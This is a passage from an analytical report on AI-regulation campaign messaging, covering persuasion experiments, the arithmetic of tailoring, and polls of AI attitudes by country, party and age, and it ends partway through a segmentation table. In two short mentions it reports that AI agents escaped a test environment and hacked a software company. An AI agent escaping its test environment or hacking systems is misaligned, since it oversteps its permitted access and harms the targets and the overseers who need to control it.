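# Whether one public message about controlling AI persuades people of different regions, ages and political groups

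## What it means for one message to work on different audiences

Campaigns to control artificial intelligence (AI) ask governments to limit how companies build and use it, for example through compulsory safety tests or a duty to report dangerous incidents. Their organisers include trade unions, authors' societies, people who live near a planned data centre, and protest groups such as PauseAI, which wants a halt to work on the most powerful systems. All of them need support from people of different regions, ages and political loyalties. Political scientists were studying whether one message can persuade such a varied public, or whether a campaign needs several, long before anyone campaigned about AI.

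If a campaign's whole message is "keep AI under human control, with safeguards set by law", American conservatives may object to the second half. When the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026, conservatives accepted government regulation only grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation", according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which names no funder. Most Americans under 30 already think AI is bad for society. In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 65% of them said so, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Most British adults already seem to agree with the message. In *UK Compass*, a 2026 report on British attitudes, 85% want stronger laws to make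 AI safe.

The campaign could send all three audiences the same sentence, called a broad message. Or it could tailor the message, choosing for each audience the version it expects to work best, perhaps a list of named safeguards for the conservatives and something about work for the young. The figures above don't show which approach would work better, because they describe what people thought before they heard anything from the campaign.

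### Three questions about groups and messages

Groups can differ in their starting opinions, in how much a message moves them, and in which message moves them most. A difference in starting opinions does not imply either of the others, though people arguing about messaging often assume it does.

In an invented example, 80% of people in one group support legal safeguards before they hear the plain message and 84% support them afterwards, while support in another group rises from 50% to 54%. The message adds four points in each group, though the groups are still 30 points apart. If a second message, about jobs, would have added only two points in each group, the campaign should send the plain message to everybody, even though an opinion poll would show a large difference between the groups.

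In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), a book draft, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues from many randomised experiments that Americans of different parties, ages, races and levels of education respond to arguments in the same direction and by about the same amount. The effect is small, around five percentage points after an opinion article or a video advertisement. Strictly, a persuasion effect is the difference in opinion between people randomly assigned to receive a message and a control group that did not receive it. A group's baseline opinion is what it thinks without the message.

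In his opening example, Coppock and two colleagues gave some people an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax, gave a control group nothing to read, and asked everyone to rate the idea from 1 to 7. Among 860 people from an online labour market, Republicans and Democrats in the control group were more than a point apart. The article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, the control group's party gap was about two and a half points, and the article raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats.

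Coppock counts this as parallel movement because both parties moved towards the article's position, but that is a generous reading. In the online sample the Republican effect was twice the Democratic one, and the gap is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The example is better evidence for his weaker claim, that arguments don't backfire on people who start out opposed, than for his stronger one, that everyone moves equally. The article also carried the name of a Republican senator, and Coppock makes an exception for partisan signals like this. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republican respondents and lowers it among Democrats. Audiences for a campaign about AI might therefore respond alike to its content but split over who delivers it. Engagious saw a hint of this when warnings from the AI company heads Elon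 Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals and unconvincing to conservatives, but the firm had no control group, so it could not measure how far anyone moved.

Even a real difference in the size of a message's effect between groups, which statisticians call an interaction, is no reason to tailor the message. If a flat-tax campaign learns that its article works twice as well on Republicans as on Democrats, it knows where its advertising money will have the most effect. To justify a different message for Democrats, it would need a second article and evidence that it moves Democrats by more than the first article's 0.54 points.

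### The gain from tailoring

The gain from tailoring is how much more a set of tailored messages achieves than the best broad message. To calculate it, take each group's share of the public, multiply it by the effect of the message that works best in that group, and add up the results. Then subtract the effect that the best single message would have on the whole public. With *w* for a group's share and *e* for the effect of message *m* on group *g*:

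$$\text{gain} = \sum_g w_g \max_m e_{g,m} \;-\; \max_m \sum_g w_g\, e_{g,m}$$

Suppose group A is 60% of the public and group B is 40%, and the campaign has one message about jobs and one about children. The effects, again invented, are in percentage points of support.

| | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs message | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Children message | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
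| Each group's best message | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |

The jobs message works best as a broad message, at 3.8 points. Tailoring achieves 4.6 points, about a fifth more. The whole 0.8-point gain comes from group B, which is 40% of the public. In that group, the jobs message falls two points short of the best available message.

Small changes to the table can shrink or eliminate the gain from tailoring. If the children message moved group B by one point instead of four, the jobs message would work best in both groups and tailoring would add nothing, even though the jobs message would still move A by five points and B by only two. If B were a tenth of the public, the gain would shrink to 0.2 points. And if a third message moved A by five and B by four, the campaign could send it to everybody and lose nothing. The gain depends on which messages are compared, so a large gain may only mean that the campaign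 lacks a good broad message. Engagious believes it has such a message, a narrative that begins with present troubles such as jobs and harm to children, then describes a recent case of an AI system breaking out of its test environment, and ends with future dangers and six proposed safeguards. The firm reports that the message works with men and women of both ideologies, but gives no effect sizes to put in the table.

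The formula also assumes that the campaign knows the effects. If it does, the gain from tailoring can't fall below zero, because the campaign can always give every group the same message. If it only guesses what each group wants to hear, the gain can be negative. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had the AI model GPT-4 write political messages to fit each reader's characteristics. Those messages moved opinion by 4.83 points, against 6.20 for the best untailored message, a difference that was not statistically significant. A team led by Ben Tappin instead tested advertisements on more than 23,000 people, then used the results to choose which advertisement to show a new set of people. Matching on a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single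 advertisement, according to MIT News, in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Matching on several characteristics added nothing, and the benefit varied considerably between the two policies tested. The two studies used different issues and materials, so we can't attribute the difference in their results to measurement alone, but it is what one would expect if guesses about an audience are often wrong.

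The formula leaves out two drawbacks of using several messages. Several messages cost more to write and test than one, and a public message usually reaches people outside its intended audience.

### Four ways for a message to succeed

So far, "effect" has meant a change in the share of people who support something. Campaigners also use messages for other purposes, and the best message for one purpose may be poor for another.

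Agreement is the share of people who say they agree with a message when asked. It is easy to measure and easy to confuse with persuasion. A single poll can only record what voters already thought, but a reader could take the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, to mean that the measures changed minds. High agreement also limits how many more people a message can persuade. If 85% of people already support a demand, no message can raise support by more than 15 points. Liking a message is also different from being persuaded by it. Coppock finds that people move towards arguments they dislike about as much as towards arguments they like, so an audience's poor rating of an advertisement does not prove that it failed.

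Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that polls shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026 found voters broadly wary of AI, though they did not yet rank it high among the issues that decide their votes. A politician can safely ignore an opinion that nearly everyone holds but hardly anyone votes on. In advertising, salience means that people remember a message and know whose it was. Yanni used the word this way when asking on the forum LessWrong who was testing AI safety messages, and used "persuasion" to mean getting people to act, so two people comparing results may be talking about different things.

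Mobilisation means getting people to act, for example by signing a petition, writing to a representative, marching or voting. This takes time, and worry alone may not be enough to make people do it. The British research group Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, as Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports. But when the group measured willingness to act among 3,467 British adults, environmental harm came top with an index score of 100, jobs scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14. These scores come second-hand from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to stop leading with extinction. Its author attributes the pattern to people being more willing to act when they are angry, which extinction does not readily make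 them, and when the harm is happening now to people they feel responsible for.

A message can also mobilise some groups and discourage others, which an average effect can hide. Aggarwal et al. (2023) ran a field experiment on online political advertising with two million American voters and found no average effect on turnout, but small effects in opposite directions depending on people's political leaning.

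People can also support a message's demand without being persuaded by the argument for it. In the first round of Engagious's focus groups, people backed all six safeguards whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. That might be enough for a campaign that only wants a law passed, but it would not be enough for one that wants people to take the danger seriously.

### The main frames

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. The frame can change while the demand stays the same, since a call for "safeguards set by law" can follow a sentence about unemployment as easily as one about extinction. Some communications researchers use the word more broadly. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), for example, counts explanations, metaphors and values as frames, as well as issues.

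The extinction frame is the claim that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, a risk that 33% of Americans rate as high in the ABC News poll. The loss-of-control frame is the less deadly version, in which people can no longer direct AI systems or switch them off. The weapons frame is about machines that select and attack targets by themselves. The jobs frame is the most familiar. In the same poll, 65% of Americans see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs. The children frame covers damage to schooling and development, and teenagers' attachments to AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner.

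The creators' rights frame is the complaint that companies train AI on books, music and pictures without permission or payment. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* records that people at the London Book Fair carried a volume called *Don't Steal This Book*. The environment frame is about the electricity and water that data centres use, and Greenpeace's version also covers who pays the bill. The corporate power frame is the argument that AI gives a few firms a hold over society that goes well beyond profit. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute makes this argument in the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*.

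### What each kind of evidence can answer

Opinion surveys measure each group's baseline opinions and how salient the issue is to it, but not how a message would change either. Attitude segmentations, which sort people by what they think about AI instead of by age or place, have the same limit, though they may suggest better groups to tailor messages for. In forced-choice tests, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages, so the results can show whether the top message differs between groups. But the message people find most compelling may not be the one that persuades them. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested AI messages on 1,063 people and report that extinction performed worst in every demographic group, though the groups could still differ on which message performed best.

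In dial tests, listeners rate a message second by second. Dial tests and focus groups can show which phrase loses an audience and why, but they involve few people and usually have no control group. Unlike these methods, randomised experiments on AI messages measure persuasion itself, although detecting a difference between groups takes a far larger sample than detecting an average effect. American election campaigns have used randomised experiments heavily. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 of them, with more than 500,000 respondents. Experiments on tailored messages come closest to measuring how much tailoring helps, but most concern issues other than AI, so their results carry over only if opinion on AI behaves like opinion on those issues.

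Elections, petitions and local disputes provide evidence of mobilisation outside surveys, but many things besides the message affect their results. The history of coalitions can help show whether a message that wins over one part of a coalition puts off another, which tests on individual respondents cannot detect. For example, the British think tank IPPR describes a growing anti-AI coalition that includes protests over extreme risks, copyright disputes and children's safety, and a message that appeals to one of these groups may put off another.

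## What surveys show about opinion on AI by country, age and party

Pollsters have measured baseline opinion on AI in dozens of countries. In the United States, at least five national polls came out in September and October 2026. Nearly all of them found widespread worry. Their results differ on which groups worry most, and much of that variation comes from differences in the questions asked.

### Differences between countries

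In spring 2025 Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited, according to Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI*. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned. The share who were more excited was highest in Israel (29%), South Korea and Sweden (22% each) and Nigeria (20%), compared with 10% in the United States, the website Gondola reported. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones everywhere except Israel and South Korea, according to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*.

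The research company Ipsos asks people separately whether products and services that use AI make them excited and whether they make them nervous, so the same person can say yes to both. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, the two answers were almost equally common, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks. In Britain, 62% of people were nervous about such products, against an average of 50%, and only 29% were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

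The results of these surveys seem to conflict on Brazil. Ipsos places Latin America among the hopeful regions, while about half of Brazilians told Pew that they were mainly concerned. One country can differ from its regional average, and people can like AI products while disliking the spread of AI through daily life. The difference may also come from the samples. Pew found that people who use the internet less often are more likely to be concerned, so any survey that reaches few of them will make a country look more hopeful than it is.

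South-East Asia has the strongest reputation for optimism about AI, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, according to *Public Opinion* (2026) from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI. But people can expect a profound change and dread it. The figures also come from Ipsos, so they don't independently confirm the Ipsos surveys.

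One explanation for the differences between countries is that hopes of economic growth may make people like AI. In an earlier 30-country edition of the survey, the publics most excited about AI, such as those in Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those that most expected it to help their economies, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. This correlation between national averages fits that explanation, but a population that is optimistic about the future in general would also say yes to both questions.

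Hearing more about AI may also make people worry more. Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI* reports that people in richer countries such as Japan, Germany, France and the United States have heard more about AI than people in India and Kenya. But within countries, frequent internet users are less concerned, and South Korea is both rich and comparatively excited. No experiment supports either explanation. For a campaign in Kenya, low awareness may matter more than its cause, because a message about controlling AI would first have to explain what AI is.

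### Republicans and Democrats

American opinion on AI did not divide clearly by party in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Pew found that Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in 2023, but by 2025 Republican concern had fallen by nine points and Democratic concern had risen from 46% to 51%.

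Two events in 2026 might have divided Democrats and Republicans on AI. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and hacked the software company Hugging Face. In late September President Donald Trump, a Republican who rejects calls for more regulation, signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies under which the companies police themselves. In every later poll that gives figures by party, Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans.

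| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, early 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, May 2026 | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July 2026 | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
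| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC News, 9–13 October 2026 | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | ABC News, 9–13 October 2026 | 80% | 54% | 26 |

Most rows in the table come from different survey questions, so the split that appears to open within a year may not reflect a change in opinion. The two questions on regulation are nearly alike, and they show almost the same gap before the summer and after the accord. The earlier figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, as reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. The share of Republicans who wanted more regulation was 53% earlier in the year and 54% in October, so these figures give no sign that the accord reassured them.

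The evidence on the speed of AI is less clear. Between May and July the gap between the parties in YouGov's polls grew by three points, which is too little to distinguish from sampling error. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, found a 22-point gap in late September. The gap may have widened over the late summer, or the two pollsters may reach different people. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and their funders, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and also found Democrats more worried than Republicans, shortly before Pew found them level. Pew would have to repeat its question to show whether the parties are still level. All these polls preceded the midterm elections of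 3 November, so they can't show how the results affected opinion.

Democrats and Republicans disagree much less about some AI risks than about others. In the ABC News poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems and eliminate many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH. So did majorities on the risk that people will lose the ability to make decisions without AI, at 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans. The parties split on economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called a high risk. For human extinction, the figures were 40% and 24%.

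About eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most people in both parties support both aims. Republicans care more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats care more about the environment. So a broad message about human control or jobs would start with support in both parties, but only a minority of Republicans would already agree with one about inequality.

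The word "government" complicates a message about regulating AI, because Democrats, the voters keenest on regulation, trust the government less than Republicans do to carry it out. In 2025, 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, according to Mahoning Matters (2025). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that by February 2026 Democrats had also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and industry to regulate AI. Independent testing might therefore be a good demand for a broad message.

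Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In ABC News's poll, the figures were 26%, 19% and 49%. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports a significant Democratic advantage among voters, which is hard to reconcile with the near tie in AP-NORC's poll. Even if Democrats do lead, a large group would still trust neither party on AI.

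State polls can differ from national ones on local questions. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia in October 2026, found that 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more data centres for AI. Yet 61% of Republicans in the same poll wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. In the national ABC News poll, 58% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own community.

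### Concern, use and support for rules by age

Concern about AI among Americans overall jumped between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and then seemed to level off. Pew's figures by age show a different pattern. The table gives the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI, from McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

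| Age | December 2022 | Summer 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 52% |

The total is the same in 2023 and 2026 because concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Pew's series begins in 2021, but the table starts with the first survey that used the present wording. The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech (Pew Research Center, 2026).

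A separate Gallup series, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), also shows young Americans becoming more negative about AI. The share of those aged 18 to 29 who believed that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, compared with 39% of all adults.

Most American adults under 30 use chatbots, yet this age group is the most sceptical about AI's future, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026), which draws on a February 2026 survey of more than 5,000 adults. Young people are also more likely than older people to trust AI, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say AI will reduce the number of jobs* (2026), but they distrust the companies. Gallup found that only 20% of 18-to-29-year-olds trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier, while 41% had no trust in them at all. A message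 about the companies behind chatbots might therefore suit young people better than one telling them to be suspicious of the chatbots themselves.

Polls disagree on whether young people are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs, though jobs look like the natural subject for a message to them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Gen Z to be the most pessimistic generation about jobs. CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs. In Pew's survey, 73% of under-30s expected fewer jobs over 20 years, about the same as other age groups under 65. Gallup asked about the next ten years, and 75% of under-30s expected fewer jobs, compared with 84% of people aged 45 to 59.

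Part of the answer may be that predicting fewer jobs in the country is different from fearing for one's own. In YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), young adults were more worried than older adults about jobs they depended on. They were also more likely to think that AI would bring economic gains for everyone. A campaign that aimed its jobs message only at young adults would miss the middle-aged workers who, in Gallup's survey, were the most likely to expect losses.

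Support for caution does not vary consistently with age either. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose caution, and voters under 30 were more likely to do so than those aged 65 and over, according to Balara (2025). When Fox News asked in early 2026 whether the use of AI was moving too fast, the over-65s were more worried than the under-30s, according to *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (Fox News). The mention of China may explain the reversal, by giving older voters who disliked the pace of AI a reason to accept it. By September 2026, the age gap on speed had also reversed, with 70% of under-30s and 60% of people aged 60 and over telling AP-NORC that AI was going too fast.

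Young Americans are unusual in this respect. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be concerned about AI, so a campaign that found a receptive young audience in the United States might not find one abroad.

### How the question changes the answer

In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI development was moving too fast. In July, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, 71% of those who gave an opinion told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. The July poll reports this share as 63%, but its answers add up to 89% (63 out of 89 is 71%), while the May answers add up to 100%. About a tenth of people in July must have given some other answer, probably that they weren't sure, which YouGov either did not offer in May or left out of the results.

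Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also reports 63% for February 2026, with 16% not sure. That is 75% of people with an opinion. When two surveys have different shares of unsure respondents, comparing their headline figures is therefore not enough to tell whether opinion differs.

Poll results on regulation differ by far more. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for regulation, reports in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that 97% of Americans told Gallup in September 2025 that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, only 65% said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, and 26% thought the level of regulation was about right. People who think the present rules are adequate would agree with Gallup's statement but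 not with Annenberg's "too little".

Republicans' answers vary most with the question asked. In the Gallup survey, 79% of them wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In the Annenberg survey, 53% said the government had done too little. The lower figure is the better guide for a campaign for new laws, because the higher one includes people who would be content with existing laws.

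Sponsors also choose the questions. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 21 countries for Google and reported that people preferred fostering advances through AI to protecting the industries it affects. By contrast, eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that protecting the country's workforce was highly important. The surveys covered different countries, but Google's respondents also apparently had to pick one aim over the other, while AP-NORC's could call every aim important. People also sympathise more easily with "workers" than with "industries".

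Rethink Priorities came closer to a proper test of wording by showing different versions of a statement to different parts of its sample. The first version expressed concern about harms such as biased algorithms and violations of privacy. The second said that these harms deserved attention ahead of more speculative dangers. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 with the first and 1.0 with the second. People who agreed with either version also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger. Most of the public seems to worry about both present and catastrophic harms, and to agree less with a statement that plays down either, although campaigners who specialise in one kind sometimes play down the other.

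### Whether concern about losing control has halved

The Seismic Foundation, a group that studies public opinion on AI, co-wrote a paper called *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which reports that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at about 60%. Some campaigners say Seismic found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and they cite the supposed fall as a reason not to lead with loss of control in messages. Those two figures circulate without the wording of the questions behind them, so it is impossible to tell whether people changed their minds or answered different questions.

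The share of people reported as concerned about AI depends partly on which answers are counted. In a 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults, 31% were extremely concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use", 27% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, according to Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*. Verasight added these together and reported that 85% were concerned. Counting only the top two answers would have given 58%, and counting only the top answer would have given 31%. One set of answers can therefore produce figures close to both 60% and 36%. Such figures could also come from a question that asks people to pick their main worries from a list, where adding more items can reduce the share who pick any one of them.

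Other trends make a real halving unlikely. Ipsos reports that attitudes across its countries have shifted little since 2023. In the United States, Pew's measure of concern has stayed between 50% and 52% over the same period, and Gallup's measure of harm rose by eight points in the past year. None of these questions is specifically about control, but it would be strange for that one fear to fall sharply while general concern held steady or grew. When Seismic Foundation announced its survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, it said concern was "on the edge of breaking through to the mainstream" (*On the Razor's Edge*), which would be an odd way to describe a public that was losing interest. A change in the question or in the counting more likely explains the fall. Until someone compares the two wordings, campaigners have no good reason to use the fall as evidence against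 a message about human control.

### Why wide agreement does not show what will work

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. More people than before also wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though it still ranked behind inflation and the economy.

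The agreement may also be mild. Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, so someone who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited counts as more concerned. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried, and 56% said only a little or not at all. Pew's finding that half of Americans were more concerned than excited came within a few months of that survey, and both results could be right.

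People also tend to see AI as a problem for society more than for themselves. In the ABC News poll, 57% said it was bad for society, but half of respondents, and 57% of Republicans, said it was good for them personally. In *What's scaring people about AI*, Travis M. reports a similar contrast, with 55% of participants highly concerned about effects on society and an almost even split over effects on themselves. Someone who finds AI useful at work but bad for the country can sincerely tell a pollster that it needs more regulation and still give it little thought when voting.

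Republican opinion on AI shows that a politician can dismiss a policy many voters want and still keep their approval. About six in ten Republicans identify with Trump's MAGA movement, and 80% of them approve of his handling of AI, as do 49% of other Republicans, which works out to about 68% of the whole party. But 54% of Republicans say the government is not doing enough to regulate AI. Those two shares add up to 122%, so at least a fifth of Republicans, allowing for sampling error, want more regulation and also approve of a president who dismisses calls for it. A campaign needs these voters to put pressure on Trump or their member of Congress.

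A poll can't show which message would get people to act, because people who give the same answer may have different reasons for it. A nurse worried about her patients' privacy and a truck driver worried about his job might both want more regulation, but neither might care about the other's reason. The surveys suggest that human control and jobs are the clearest candidates for a broad message that could appeal to both parties, but a campaign would still have to find out which words lead people to act.

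## How researchers divide the public by attitude to AI

Some researchers group people by their answers to many questions at once, because age and party don't reveal why people want AI regulated. They treat people who answer alike as one audience, or segment. The Seismic Foundation has done this across five countries. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) does it for the United Kingdom, following an earlier American study, *California AI Compass*, by Diffusion, the research organisation Stone runs. Seismic and Diffusion both favour stronger regulation and offer their segments as a guide for campaigners.

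### How Seismic made its segments

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents saw fifteen pairs of opposing statements about AI and the world, and marked their position on a scale between the statements in each pair. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains how the analysts used those fifteen answers to give each person a single label.

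This example of the method uses two questions and five invented respondents. On the jobs scale, 0 means "AI will create jobs" and 10 means "AI will destroy jobs". On the fairness scale, 0 means "everyone will gain from AI" and 10 means "only the rich will gain".

| Respondent | Jobs | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 |
| Ed | 5 | 5 |
| Cara | 9 | 8 |
| Dev | 8 | 9 |

Seismic's analysts first rescaled the answers so that every question had the same average and spread. Otherwise, a question on which people used the whole scale would have counted for more than one on which they stayed near the middle. The analysts also weighted the answers so that each country counted equally.

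They then used principal component analysis, which replaces the answers with new scores called components, each a weighted sum of a person's answers. The first component is the sum on which respondents differ most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible without overlapping with earlier ones. In the example, people who expect job losses also expect unfairness, so the first component is the sum of the two rescaled answers and contains 98% of the variation. This step stops five questions about jobs from outweighing one about children when the researchers sort people into groups. In Seismic's real data, the first three components contained only 49% of the variation, so people's answers did not reduce to one or two underlying attitudes.

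The next step finds the groups. A Gaussian mixture model treats respondents as points in space and assumes that they come from several overlapping clouds:

$$f(s) = w_1 N(s;\, m_1, V_1) + \dots + w_K N(s;\, m_K, V_K)$$

Here *s* is a person's set of component scores, *f(s)* is how common such scores are, and *K* is the number of clouds. Each cloud has a share of the public *w*, a centre *m* and a spread *V*, and *N* is the bell curve in several dimensions. The computer starts from a guess, calculates each person's chance of belonging to each cloud, adjusts the clouds to fit, and repeats these steps until the clouds stop changing. With two clouds, one would centre on Ann and Ben and the other on Cara and Dev. Ed would have a 50% chance of belonging to each.

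Seismic put each respondent in their most likely segment. This is harmless for Cara but not for Ed, who would have counted as a full member of the worried segment if he had marked the jobs scale slightly higher. A description of "the typical member" doesn't show how many people like Ed a segment contains.

The analysts also had to choose the number of clouds. More clouds always fit the data at least as well, so they used the Bayesian Information Criterion, which charges a price for complexity:

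$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\log \hat{L} + k \log n$$

*L̂* measures how well the model fits, *k* is the number of quantities it has to estimate and *n* is the number of respondents. A lower score is better. With 10,000 respondents, an extra quantity lowers the score only if it raises the log of *L̂* by more than about 4.6. Seismic chose twenty segments using this criterion.

That result doesn't mean there are twenty kinds of people, because the criterion favours models that accurately describe the shape of the data. If many respondents left their marks near the middle of the scale or pushed them to one end, the model might need several bell-shaped distributions to describe one continuous range of opinion. Seismic also designed its statements to polarise, which makes divisions easier to find.

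### The people Seismic wants to reach

Seismic picked out five of the twenty segments. Their members were more ready than most people to take civic action, and were also either unusually worried about some aspect of AI or thought their jobs were exposed to it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* profiles the two it describes as most promising.

Tech-Positive Urbanites number 20.2 million across the five countries, roughly 4% of adults. They are highly educated, mostly work in mid-level white-collar jobs and join protests more often than others in their countries. They are keen users of AI and are more willing than average to let it manage their money or mentor their children. They worry most about their own work, and are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.

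World Guardians number 31.2 million, roughly 7% of adults. They are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive, though the paper gives no party preference for either segment. They vote and sign petitions, and worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. Among them, 57% worry about AI decisions in warfare and 54% about AI decisions in politics. Six in ten say there is too little regulation, the highest share of any segment.

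Seismic calls these segments the easiest to mobilise, but it selected them for being worried and active, so their worry and activity can't also count as evidence that the segmentation works. Picking the highest-scoring groups out of twenty also tends to overstate their scores, because some will have scored high partly by chance. When Seismic later ranked messages in a forced-choice test, it reported the results by theme and by demographic group, not by segment. The idea that Tech-Positive Urbanites respond more than other people to a message about jobs remains a sensible guess.

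### Six British mindsets and five Californian ones

In Stone's survey, 85% of British adults wanted stronger laws on AI. YouGov collected answers from 2,911 people in November and December 2025, and the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation paid for the work. Stone identified six groups, called "mindsets", using latent class analysis, which looks for sets of people with similar patterns of answers. The questions covered concern, excitement, trust, the pace of AI and who would gain from it.

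In the table, Reform UK is a right-wing populist party, and the Greens are to the left of Labour, the governing party.

| Mindset | Share | Typical members | Party leaning | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 67% aged 55 or over; 31% have used AI | 40% Reform | Fakes and doctored pictures |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 58% women; 44% aged 55 or over | 28% Green, 25% Reform | AI moving too fast (89%) and escaping control |
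| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 72% middle-class; 82% have used AI | 40% Green | The wealthy taking the gains (86%) |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 66% men; many work in technology | Rate the Conservative leader less badly than Labour's or Reform's | Few worries; 58% are excited |
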